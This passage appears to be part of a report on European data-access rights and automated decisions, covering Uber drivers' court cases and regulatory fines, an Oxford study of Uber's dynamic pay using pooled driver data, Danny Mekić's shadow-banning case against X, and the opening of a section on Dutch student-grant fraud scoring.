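Two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, soon went back to court because they thought Uber had not obeyed the order. The District Court agreed on 5 October 2023. The union, ADCU, gives the fullest account in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, which quotes the judge at length.

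Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic. According to the union, Uber sent nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic that had led to the flags. Uber again argued that the decisions were not automated, and that it had to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge rejected these arguments and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business makes money.

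The appeal court had attached a penalty of €4,000 a day to its order. By October, Uber owed the drivers €584,000 for 146 days, and the sum was still growing. Uber asked the judge to suspend or cap the penalty. She refused because she thought a high, uncapped penalty could give Uber enough reason to comply.

The amount was probably not high for Uber. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion, or roughly €4,000 every three seconds. A company that values its fraud model or pay formula could rationally pay such a penalty for years. For a driver, the penalty is worth more than many years of fares. But it compensates the driver for not getting an explanation, and the October judgment established only that Uber owed the money.

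The order the drivers won was easier to enforce than the vague Austrian one in CK's case, because it specifically required Uber to disclose factors and weights. A judge could see without any technical knowledge that Uber's reply left them out.

### Two fines that began with French drivers

Drivers in France took the cheaper route of complaining to the regulator. On 12 June 2020, the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint with the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 21 Uber drivers, and about 150 more joined later. The CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which supervises Uber because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam.

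The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined Uber €10 million in a decision of 11 December 2023, announced in January 2024. Its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) describes how hard it was for drivers to make an access request and use the reply. To find the request form in the app, a driver had to open the menu and choose "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns". Two more steps and a login followed. Uber argued that the GDPR sets no maximum number of clicks, that phone screens are small and that drivers use the menu every day. The AP accepted that layered menus can be helpful, but thought that the many steps and their unhelpful names together made it too hard to submit a request. Uber ended this breach in February 2022 by adding a privacy centre to the app.

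Uber replied with CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. In France and the Netherlands, where people write decimals with a comma, a spreadsheet program may not recognise the columns and may display a jumble. Uber gave no instructions for fixing this. It said that CSV files are good for analysis and that drivers could look up how to open them. The AP did not object to the format, but it held that drivers should not have to work this out alone.

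Uber explained the values in the files in 26 pages of notes, which were available only in English. It argued that French drivers must pass an exam that includes basic English. The AP found that a candidate could pass with four correct answers out of 20 in the English part, and that the level tested is enough to read menus and timetables but not notes on telematics data. Uber began offering the notes in French and other languages in June 2022. The fine also covered vague or missing information in the privacy notice, such as how long Uber kept data and which countries it sent them to.

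The AP based these findings on the rules for clear communication and privacy notices in Articles 12 and 13. Its investigators had also alleged breaches of Article 15, but the AP found the evidence insufficient. The decision is still among the most useful on access in practice, because the AP treated a reply that people cannot open or read as a breach. The AP did not address whether Uber had to explain any algorithm.

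The other fine, of €824,990,000, did concern algorithms. The AP announced it in August 2026, and only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. The AP had separately fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the 2026 case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. When Uber's systems flagged possible fraud, they temporarily blocked the driver's account. They also temporarily blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

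The AP based this fine on the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 and the duty to inform people in Article 13. It did not rely on Article 15, so it did not decide whether Uber had answered any driver's access request properly. The finding could still help a driver who makes such a request, because Article 15(1)(h) applies to the same type of decision. The finding is not final. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has appealed and has stopped the practices.

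Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). It also told Reuters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). Uber's claim about permanent deactivations is hard to reconcile with the 2023 appeal ruling, in which the court treated the permanent closure of three drivers' accounts as solely automated. Uber may mean that an employee always took the final step, but the court had decided that this was not enough to stop a decision from being solely automated.

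A better argument is that a suspension may be brief, since an hour without the app is not obviously a "similarly significant" effect. Whether a block met that standard would depend on how long it lasted and how much the driver relied on Uber. Losing two days' income might affect a driver with rent due more than being refused a phone contract at €10 a month.

### What the drivers gained

The drivers' clearest gains were legal. They established in the Netherlands that a decision still counts as automated if its human review is only token, that trade secrecy does not justify refusing a request completely, and that workers may coordinate their requests. They gained less information. Six months after winning on appeal, and more than three years after the union had started raising money, two drivers still had no proper explanation of why Uber's software had flagged them. The court also awarded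 no damages in March 2021, Vice reported.

Ordinary copies of data may have been more useful to drivers than the explanations. In 2026, the foundation Stichting WIE International brought a collective action against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates trips through unlawful automated decisions. The foundation obtained trip data through access requests and had the economics consultancy Oxera estimate drivers' losses. Oxera provisionally estimates that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. For Britain the figures are 66.7% and £5,337. These are one party's claims and no court has tested them, but the drivers could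 not have made them without the data.

The foundation also says that drivers still don't know which data Uber uses to set their pay or what it infers from that data. If so, the appeal court's order to explain matching and pricing has not made the system clear to them. The order covered only the drivers who had sued, so any other driver who wants the same explanation has to ask for it separately.

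Very little of this would have happened without organised support. The union raised the money, and the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, had help from the barrister and AI specialist Jacob Turner, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The drivers also had to know what to ask for. The District Court had told drivers to be more specific, but a person who has never heard of batched matching or a fraud probability score is unlikely to request an explanation of either. An organisation that has seen hundreds of replies can learn these terms and use them in the next request.

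It could also afford to appeal after a loss. When the first ruling on the closed accounts went Uber's way, a driver acting alone would have had no explanation and no income from Uber, and would have had to decide whether to pay for an appeal. The French drivers avoided most of that expense, and the AP could demand evidence that they could not. But they also relied on an association to bring their complaint, they waited more than six years for the decision on automated blocking, and they will not receive the fine if Uber pays it.

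## Measuring Uber's pay algorithm with drivers' own data

The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam for an explanation of its algorithms obtained little. Other drivers have made more use of the ordinary copy of their data. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled the records that 258 British drivers obtained through access requests and measured the effects of Uber's pay algorithm without access to the algorithm itself. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, calls the study the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the country.

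Uber's fares in Britain originally depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. Drivers could see the passenger's fare in their weekly earnings reports. In February 2023 Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and drivers' accounts suggest that it had reached the whole country by that summer. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently, depending on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed the passenger's fare from the weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers about it. A driver who accepts a trip for £14 can't tell whether the passenger is paying £16 or £28. But Uber's replies to access requests still included the passenger's fare.

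### From 258 replies to one dataset

The University of Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years, partly in its London office. Drivers who joined the organisation's scheme signed an affidavit that let it request all their Uber data and receive the replies for them. ADCU organised a similar campaign because, according to its sign-up page, *Do you work for Uber or UberEats and live in the UK*, Uber delays and then sends incomplete data when drivers ask individually. The study used replies that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024. Since each reply went back years, they include at least 100,000 trips for every year from 2016.

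A typical reply consisted of 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them CSV tables from different parts of Uber's systems. To find out what the columns meant, the researchers used a guidance document from Uber, compared the tables with drivers' weekly earnings reports and checked their interpretation with drivers. They then wrote a program that cleaned the tables, converted them to a common format and joined them. It ran in Worker Info Exchange's office, on a dedicated laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. Before the data went to Oxford, another program removed names, e-mail addresses and other sensitive fields, and replaced each driver's Uber number with a code that Worker Info Exchange could trace back to the driver but the researchers could not.

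At a workshop, 15 drivers helped decide what to measure. They were particularly interested in how their monthly net pay had changed. Most also valued a graph of hourly pay under two definitions of working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available for work. Drivers at the workshop called the line that included this waiting time "the real line".

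To calculate hourly pay, the researchers added up everything Uber had paid a driver in a week, subtracted Uber's charges and divided the result by the hours worked. From 2020 to 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour under Uber's definition of hours worked and £15.98 under the tribunal's. Drivers still had to cover fuel, insurance and maintenance out of this pay.

### Uber's share of a £64 fare

Uber's share was harder to calculate because the files have no trip number to link a fare to a payment. The researchers used timestamps to match the "original fare" in Trips.csv with what Uber paid the driver, listed in Payments.csv.

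One driver at the workshop had asked a passenger what she was paying. She said £64, and the driver was getting £32. If the trip ended at 18:42 (an invented time), the driver's files would contain these entries:

| File | Time | Entry | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips.csv | 18:42 | Original fare | £64 |
| Payments.csv | 18:42 | Payment to driver | £32 |

Uber's share is what remains after paying the driver, divided by the fare:

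$$\frac{64-32}{64}=50\%$$

With a fixed commission of 25%, the driver would have received £48.

Trips before February 2022 provided a good check on this method, because payments.csv listed Uber's commission separately and it always came to the correct 20% or 25%. That month the commission entries disappeared, and "original fare" no longer matched what passengers paid. Uber had just changed its contracts in response to the Supreme Court's ruling, so that passengers paid Uber instead of the driver. Drivers and passengers confirmed to the researchers that "original fare" returned to its old meaning in February 2023. The study therefore has no figures for Uber's share in the twelve months before dynamic pricing.

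Uber also calculates its share differently. The weekly averages it shows drivers subtract passenger discounts and third-party fees, such as London's congestion charge, from its share. If it had given the passenger a £10 discount, for example, it would have kept only £22 of the £64. Binns and colleagues used the full price because they regard it as Uber's real valuation of the trip, and they could not match the fees to trips. Their method can therefore make Uber's share look larger than the amount it kept.

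### What changed after February 2023

The table compares the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, except where it gives other dates. The researchers adjusted the first two rows for inflation.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay of 114 drivers with data for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |
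| Uber's share, mean | 25% (advertised rate) | 25% (all trips since) |
| Uber's share, median | 25% (advertised rate) | 29% (all trips since) |
| Uber's revenue per trip hour after paying the driver | £8.47 (January 2020 to February 2022) | £11.70 (March 2023 to October 2024) |

Hourly pay fell by 14% with waiting time included, but by only 3% on Uber's definition, which counts only time on a trip or on the way to one. Dividing hourly pay on the first measure by hourly pay on the second gives a rough estimate of how much of each hour drivers spent on trips or on the way to them, which was about 36 minutes before the change and 32 minutes after it. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from longer waits, not lower pay for the work itself. The researchers also measured waiting time directly and found that it had risen by over an hour a week since 2022. In most months since 2023, drivers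 spent more time waiting for the next trip than carrying passengers.

Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, but its mean share did not change, which supports Uber's claim that its average share is stable. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) gives the rise without the word "median", which makes it easy to misread. The median can rise while the mean stays the same because Uber sometimes pays a driver more than the passenger's fare. Suppose a driver gets 60%, 65%, 71%, 75% and 104% of five fares. The mean is 75%, as under the old commission, but the median is 71%, which leaves Uber a median share of 29%.

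Uber can also gain while its mean share per trip stays stable, because its share tends to be larger on expensive trips. If it keeps 40% of a £50 fare and 10% of a £10 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £21 of the £60, or 35%. Binns and colleagues use this pattern to explain why Uber's revenue per trip hour, after paying the driver, rose by 38%. They do not mention inflation when reporting this revenue, so part of the rise may only reflect higher prices. The revenue figures also leave out Uber's other costs, so they are not profits.

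Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar pay beforehand and diverged afterwards, as they must when drivers are sorted by whether their pay rose or fell. The drivers who gained had accepted a slightly higher share of the trips Uber offered them, and more of their trips paid around 76% of the fare. The groups did not clearly differ in experience or hours worked. Binns and colleagues call the 114 drivers' loss larger than the loss across the full sample, although it is smaller in both pounds and per cent. The discrepancy may arise because they adjusted only the full sample's figures for inflation.

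### Whether pay became unpredictable

Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in a later year. The model used more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average, and negative if they are worse than that.

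A model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, with a score of 0.837. A model trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 when predicting pay in 2023, meaning its squared errors were about 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. A change in pay rates alone seems unlikely to produce such a bad result, but a change in what a variable meant could. The "original fare" field changed in both 2022 and 2023, though the paper does not list all the model's variables, so the model may not have used that field.

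Other results suggest that pay changed abruptly and then settled. A model trained on trips from 2023 predicted 2024 pay with a score of 0.886, the best year-to-year result in the study. Training on trips from 2019 still gave a score of 0.833 for 2024, although Binns and colleagues describe predictions from older data as consistently poor. They acknowledge that drivers may be able to rebuild their knowledge if Uber leaves the system alone. A driver would need longer than the model did, because the model learned from hundreds of people's trips at once.

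### Other reasons why pay may have fallen

The 258 drivers are a tiny part of Uber's roughly 100,000 in Britain, and they chose to take part. Their ages and sex are fairly close to those in a 2019 study that used Uber's own records. For example, 58% are under 40, against 52% in that study. But the replies date from after the change, so drivers whose pay had just fallen had the most reason to sign up, which would exaggerate the average loss. Drivers who lost so much that they quit are probably missing, which may bias the average the other way.

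Volunteer bias matters less for the variation in Uber's share of fares. If Uber took a fixed commission of 25%, no driver would get only half the fare on any trip. Under Uber's current terms, its fee can differ from trip to trip and Uber may adjust it at its discretion, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint.

It is much harder to attribute the fall in hourly pay to dynamic pricing, and Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate its effect. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed in the same period. Drivers at the workshop spoke of 10,000 new drivers, and more drivers sharing the same work would lengthen everyone's wait under any pricing system. Uber has little reason to prevent this, because it does not pay for waiting time. Uber introduced dynamic pricing gradually, so researchers could have compared cities that had it with cities that did not, but Uber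 never published the dates for each region.

The year before the change may not be a clean baseline either. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page recruiting drivers for the collective action against Uber, says that Uber introduced fares fixed in advance from 2020 and variable commissions in Britain in 2022. If so, part of the new system was already running in the "before" year, for which the files also lack usable fares. The researchers adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than Britain's main consumer price index, so the main index would probably give a smaller real loss.

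### Uber's response

Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said it did not recognise the figures, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. Uber also said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it and get a weekly summary of how much Uber kept. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025) reports Uber's statement that British drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same months of 2024.

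This total doesn't refute the study's findings. It comes to about £10,000 per driver for the quarter, but nobody can convert that into an hourly wage without knowing how many hours the drivers worked, and the total would rise if Uber recruited more drivers. The weekly summary is an improvement on having no information about Uber's share, but a weekly average can't show a driver that Uber took half of one particular fare. Uber holds the complete records and could settle most of the dispute by publishing hourly pay for all its drivers, with waiting time included.

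The critics have interests of their own. Worker Info Exchange campaigns for drivers, and its international foundation is suing Uber over the same pay system. The BBC reports that the organisation commissioned the study, but the paper names an Oxford Martin School project as its funder. The researchers published their code and data, so Uber or anyone else can check the calculations.

Later figures support the study but come from the same side of the dispute. TaxiPoint's *Uber commission rises nearly 5% in one year period* reports Worker Info Exchange's finding that Uber's average share in Liverpool rose from 25.6% in 2024 to 30.4% in 2025, while real hourly earnings fell by 7.7%. If that holds elsewhere, Uber's claim of a stable average is out of date. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports Oxera's estimate, made for the collective action, that affected British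 drivers had lost £3.44 an hour in real terms. This is close to the study's £3.14, though Oxera's figure leaves out drivers who lost nothing. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejected the allegations in that case.

### What trip records leave out

A driver's file contains the results of Uber's pricing but not the calculation. It shows the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for the £64 trip, but not the demand Uber predicted, the weight Uber gave to the route or the reason it kept half. Several formulas could have produced the same two amounts. To learn the reasons, drivers still need the explanation that the Amsterdam appeal court ordered.

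The biggest open question is whether Uber offers different drivers different pay for the same work. Its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. Each completed trip has only one driver, so its record can't show what Uber would have paid another. A fair test would need cases where Uber offered different amounts for similar trips to two drivers waiting in the same place at the same time. Such cases must be rare among 258 drivers over eight years. The statistical model explained 89% of the variation in pay within 2024. Personal targeting could account for some of the remaining 11%, but so could many things the model didn't include.

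### Pooling replies as an audit method

The same method could work for other algorithms. A group of people ask one company for the same data, someone converts the replies to a common format, and analysts calculate results from the combined data. One driver could have worked out that Uber took half of a £64 fare, but analysts needed the pooled data to find that Uber tends to take a higher commission on expensive trips. The method's main advantage over observing an app from outside is that the data come from the company's own systems.

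The company also controls those data. Uber changed a single field, which left the study without a year of fares, and an auditor who had not checked with drivers might have mistaken the new values for passengers' fares. Pooling data therefore works best when participants can verify some entries themselves, for example with receipts or screenshots.

It also requires files that somebody can read. Brave New Europe's *Uber, drivers and data* describes a driver called Guillaume who recorded what his app displayed while he worked and compared it with what he was paid. With help from the data rights group PersonalData.IO, he then compared Uber's reply to his access request with its download file, his screenshots and records from navigation apps. The audit concluded that it is "almost impossible" for a driver to get meaningful information from the data. Pooling reduces the work per driver, because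 a program that can read one Uber reply can read hundreds, at least until the format changes.

Participants have to agree both to the request and to what is done with their data afterwards. A British Uber driver's file can contain nearly a decade of working days, which could expose the driver to retaliation by the company as well as a breach of privacy. Whoever holds the pooled data becomes a controller with duties under the GDPR. The researchers drew up a data transfer agreement, assessed the privacy risks and obtained ethics committee approval. They also took legal advice on whether Uber could sue over trade secrets, and concluded that the risk was low.

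An organisation that participants trust can do much of this for them. Binns and colleagues say their study would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's long effort to mobilise drivers and press for replies, often through lawyers and complaints to regulators. They advise researchers not to undertake mass requests lightly. An organisation that campaigns against the company may find volunteers easily, but it should let people outside the campaign check its analysis.

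This method has a fairly secure legal basis. Each person uses their own right of access and can authorise someone else to send the request. The Amsterdam courts did not accept that coordinated requests are an abuse, though proposed EU changes could weaken that position. Article 80 of the GDPR separately lets people mandate a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf, and to claim compensation where national law allows it. The mandate that drivers sign for the collective action, published by WIE International, relies on these provisions.

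Data donation is a simpler variant. Participants obtain their own files, often with a company's standard download tool, and give them to researchers. Binns and colleagues cite several examples, including a 2020 study of ad targeting on Twitter, now X, by Miranda Wei and colleagues. Each file covers only the advertisements aimed at one user, so researchers need many files to see which kinds of targeting are common. Donation is quicker than a formal request, but researchers get only what the tool exports, with the gaps that Pöhn and Gruschka found. They also depend on volunteers, and may need far more of them to detect discrimination against a small group than to study average pay.

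Some drivers' groups collect data without using access requests. In *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025), researchers and a Colorado drivers' union built a tool that gathers drivers' records to estimate how much of each fare a platform keeps. The tool collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers in 18 months. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that makes platforms show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. New York and Chicago go further and publish ride-hailing trip data. These public records don't depend on volunteers, and drivers don't have to request them one by one.

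## An X user who was hidden from search results

A social media user whose posts are hidden from search results, a practice often called shadow banning, may not notice, because the posts still appear on their own screen. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reports that Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher and privacy activist, learned of it only when other users of X (formerly Twitter) told him they couldn't find him. He sued X in Amsterdam under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

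The Amsterdam District Court set out the facts in its GDPR ruling (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan people's chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged it as a possible breach of the rules against child abuse, and his account and posts stopped appearing in searches. On 16 October, X reviewed the case again, found the restriction unjustified and lifted it. X did not tell him about the restriction or its removal.

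### How a platform hides an account

A platform can hide a post without deleting it because storing posts and finding them are separate jobs. When somebody posts, a program called a classifier checks the content and may attach a label, such as "possible child exploitation", to the post or the account. When somebody else searches, the search program collects the matching posts and leaves out those with certain labels. A ranking program can use the same labels to move posts further down a feed.

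The District Court described X's classifier as a system that selects posts by particular words. X said one flagged post can lead to a temporary restriction on the whole account, as happened to Mekić. It also said it had safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers. The safeguards evidently failed here, since X told the court that Mekić was a journalist working on a doctorate about automated decisions.

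The label on Mekić's post is his personal data because it is an assessment of something he wrote. The District Court relied on the CJEU's 2017 ruling about an examiner's comments. The restriction and the record of it also concern him. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion on the case, adds that the CJEU has expressly included log files in the right of access. The rule that a certain word triggers a restriction is not his personal data, because it applies to everybody.

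### What Mekić asked for and what X sent

Two days after the post, Mekić asked X for all his data about the "search ban". On 15 October he widened the request to a full copy of his data, its sources and recipients, internal notes, and any blacklists or restrictions on his account. He also asked which automated decisions X had made about him, how they worked, how he could challenge them, and what X did to prevent errors and discrimination.

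X replied on 14 November by pointing him to parts of its privacy policy. He went to court three days later. In January 2024, X wrote again, identified the post and said that no outside organisation had prompted the restriction.

The District Court ruled on 4 July 2024 that neither reply was good enough. The privacy policy described only how X might use people's data, so it could not show Mekić what X had done with his. The judge compared the result to a picture puzzle, because Mekić never got a clear overview. X also had to name the recipients of his data, since it stated in its policy that it shares data with others.

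The January letter was more specific but came three months after the request. It also only summarised the data, without the context he needed to check whether X had acted accurately and lawfully. X argued that he had asked only about the restriction. The judge disagreed, and added that if X was unsure what the request covered, it should have asked him.

### Labels, blacklists and the Guano log

At the hearing, Mekić listed the records he particularly wanted. They included "reputation scores", which he said X uses when it decides on restrictions, and an internal system called Guano.

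X denied using labels or reputation scores. Mekić had submitted images showing labels on certain accounts, so the judge did not believe the denial and ordered X to give him more detailed access to both. X also denied keeping a blacklist. Mekić's only evidence of one was press reports and his own experience, and the judge rejected that request. The judge also found too little evidence that X had reported Mekić to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, or that a human rights group had contacted X about him.

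If a company denies that a record exists, the requester therefore needs some evidence that it does, which is difficult to get when the record is internal. This was easier with Guano, because X accepted that the system existed and did not dispute that it lists every action taken on an account in chronological order. The judge held that this list was personal data and that X had to provide it in context.

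The log is probably more useful to a user than a bare list of labels showing how X classified the account, because its dated entries can show when X did so and what followed. They may also reveal old restrictions that no longer have any visible effect.

### A five-day restriction as an automated decision

X had to supply the log whether or not it had made an automated decision, but it had to explain the restriction only if the decision was solely automated and significantly affected Mekić.

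X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. The District Court rejected this, since people design every such system. The test was whether a person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account, and nobody had. A person was involved only in the later review, which lifted the restriction.

The judge found the effect significant for two reasons. Mekić used his account to promote himself professionally, so a loss of reach affected his work. X might also have reported him to NCMEC, which could have led to a criminal complaint in the United States and to him being refused entry there.

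The second reason is weaker than the first, because X denied reporting him and the judge had found no evidence that it did. European guidelines allow a court to consider the effects a decision could have, but almost any accusation could have serious consequences if enough other things went wrong. The first reason mainly helps people who use X for work. Someone who posts holiday photographs for 40 followers would find it harder to show that being hidden from search results for five days affected them significantly.

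X had to give Mekić information that would help him contest the decision, such as the factors it had considered, and enough detail for him to understand the reasons. He had not asked for the algorithm, and the judge wrote that he had no right to it.

The court gave X one month to comply and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay, the same rate Uber faced. The judge thought a penalty was necessary because X had not shown that it took its GDPR duties seriously.

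### From blacked-out notes to the appeal ruling

X had told the District Court that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, which it feared Mekić would publish. The judge found that X had barely supported this claim and had not linked it to particular data. X appealed, and it also released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić received only about 10% of his data. The two sides returned to court in March 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that the District Court upheld the penalty payments.

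On appeal, X argued that the notes would reveal how its moderation systems, spam filters and advertising settings work, and that bad actors could use this to get around them. A spammer may learn little from one Guano log, but could compare the logs of many accounts with their posts and work out which words had triggered a label.

Irion and colleagues thought the risk was small. They argued that Guano records the results of moderation, not the method, and that reconstructing a complex, changing system would take a lot of data. They also pointed out that spammers can test X without an access request, by posting something and checking whether it appears in a search. These are good arguments, though the three had not seen the notes. Their suggestion that identity checks would deter spammers with anonymous accounts is less convincing, because logging in is usually enough to pass such a check.

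They also doubted that the notes were trade secrets at all, because no competitor would gain much from the moderation history of one account.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided to read the unredacted notes itself, much as the CJEU had prescribed in CK's credit-score case. On 14 April 2026 the court ruled largely in Mekić's favour. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) goes through the ruling by type of information:

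| What X had blacked out | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for content unsuitable for work | Disclose | X did not show how telling this user would help anyone evade its systems |
| Advertising labels | Disclose | They show a level of reliability, not how the system works |
| Spam labels | Disclose | They were few and partly outdated, and X showed no concrete risk |
| Account security data | Disclose | They differed little from what he already knew |
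| Technical data | Disclose | X gave only general objections |
| Employees' names | Withhold | They are other people's data, and he did not want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Withhold | They could show bots how fast X reacts, and the day is enough |

X could withhold information only where it named a specific harm rather than a general risk. The exception for exact times is reasonable in this case but could cause problems in others, because timing can help to show that a computer made the decision, as it did in the Austrian energy case. A user who gets only the date can't tell whether X restricted an account two seconds after a post or hours later, after an employee had considered it. Mekić didn't need the exact time to prove that the restriction was automated, because the District Court had already found that it was. A court could protect X's response times and still require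 X to state whether a person took part in the decision.

The order took effect immediately, again with a penalty of €4,000 for each day X did not comply. Mekić had made his first request about the five-day restriction two and a half years earlier.

### The duty to give reasons without being asked

Mekić had also brought a small claim against X, which the District Court decided on 5 July 2024, a day after the GDPR ruling. Golunova (2024) explains in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that the court held X had broken Article 17 of the DSA by hiding his account without telling him, and Article 12 by not designating a single point of contact for users.

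Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content or account, whether by deletion or by reducing visibility, must send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must describe the restriction, give the facts and the law or platform rule behind it, and say whether it used automation. It also sends an anonymised copy to a public database run by the European Commission.

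Contract law also applied, because Mekić paid for a Premium subscription. X's terms allowed it to suspend paid services for any reason without notice. According to the case note *Shadowbanned on X*, the court considered this term unfair, so X could not rely on it, even though its aim was to stop child abuse material. Mekić won compensation in this case. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believed this to be the first damages award under the DSA. The order to hand over the labels and the log, with its daily penalty, was made under the GDPR.

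Both the GDPR and the DSA required X to notify him. In the GDPR ruling, the District Court held that Articles 13 and 14 required X to tell him about the automated decision when X made it. For most users the DSA is the stronger basis for notice, because it applies even if the effect is minor or an employee made the decision. But a DSA statement of reasons covers only a single restriction, not the rest of the account's history or labels that have not led to a restriction.

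An access request can also reveal that a platform failed to send a statement it was required to send. Irion and colleagues call the two rights complementary because compliance with Article 17 is hard to check from outside. An individual can't easily use the Commission's database to check, because its entries are anonymised.

Some users never get a statement, because Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. This could matter in many cases. Irion and colleagues cite X's own figures for the six months to March 2025, when it took about 4.5 million moderation actions in the Netherlands under its own rules, 97% of them automated measures against spam and manipulation. Many of the accounts probably were spam, but a genuine user whom the software mistakes for a spammer may get no notice and would have to send an access request to find out.

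### Users who never learn of a restriction

A user can ask X for their Guano log, all labels and scores, and a record of every past or present restriction, even if nothing seems wrong. The ruling makes this request easier to write because it includes the log's name. It also makes it harder for X to refuse by citing secrecy in general terms. The user doesn't have to show that a restriction significantly affected them to get the log.

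However, most people won't think to request their data. Mekić found out because other people noticed that his account had disappeared from searches. Someone whose posts are only ranked lower will see fewer replies, which can also happen because readers find the posts uninteresting.

The ruling also does not oblige X to send everyone their log. The State Secretary for Justice, Claudia van Bruggen (2026), told the Dutch parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* that the judgment shows a controller can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. But she stressed that the judgment concerned one set of facts, and she saw no new interpretation of Article 15 in it. She added that enforcing it was up to the parties. A user whom X refuses may therefore have to sue too, although the judgment should help them win.

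Mekić represented himself, which few people could do against a company with lawyers. He had also asked the Dutch consumer and market regulator, the ACM, to act against X. It declined in March 2025, partly because his court case was already under way. Van Bruggen defended the ACM's freedom to set such priorities. The ACM has limited resources, but its decision left Mekić to challenge X alone.

X told the District Court that its standard data export, the Data Archive, contains a user's posts, likes, account details, the advertisements they saw and information inferred for their profile. The judge thought that the archive mainly covered what the user had done rather than what X had done with the user's data, and did not accept it as an answer to the request. It is unclear whether X has since added moderation labels to the archive. The orders in Mekić's case concern his own request and do not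 require X to change the archive for everyone. A user who finds no labels there therefore can't conclude that X has never restricted their account, and should ask for the log separately.

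## Student-grant fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Dutch students whom a fraud model selected had even less information than Danny Mekić, because the inspectors who visited their homes gave no hint of why they had come.

The inspectors worked for DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. In 2024 a student in vocational education received €296.51 a month if living away from home and €90.85 if living at home, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). Some students registered at an address where they didn't live, and from 2012 to June 2023 DUO used a risk profile to decide whom to check. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way.

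### From points to a home visit

The profile was a simple formula with no machine learning. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to examine it, and Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) sets it out:

$$\text{risk score}=R_1\times(R_2+R_3)$$

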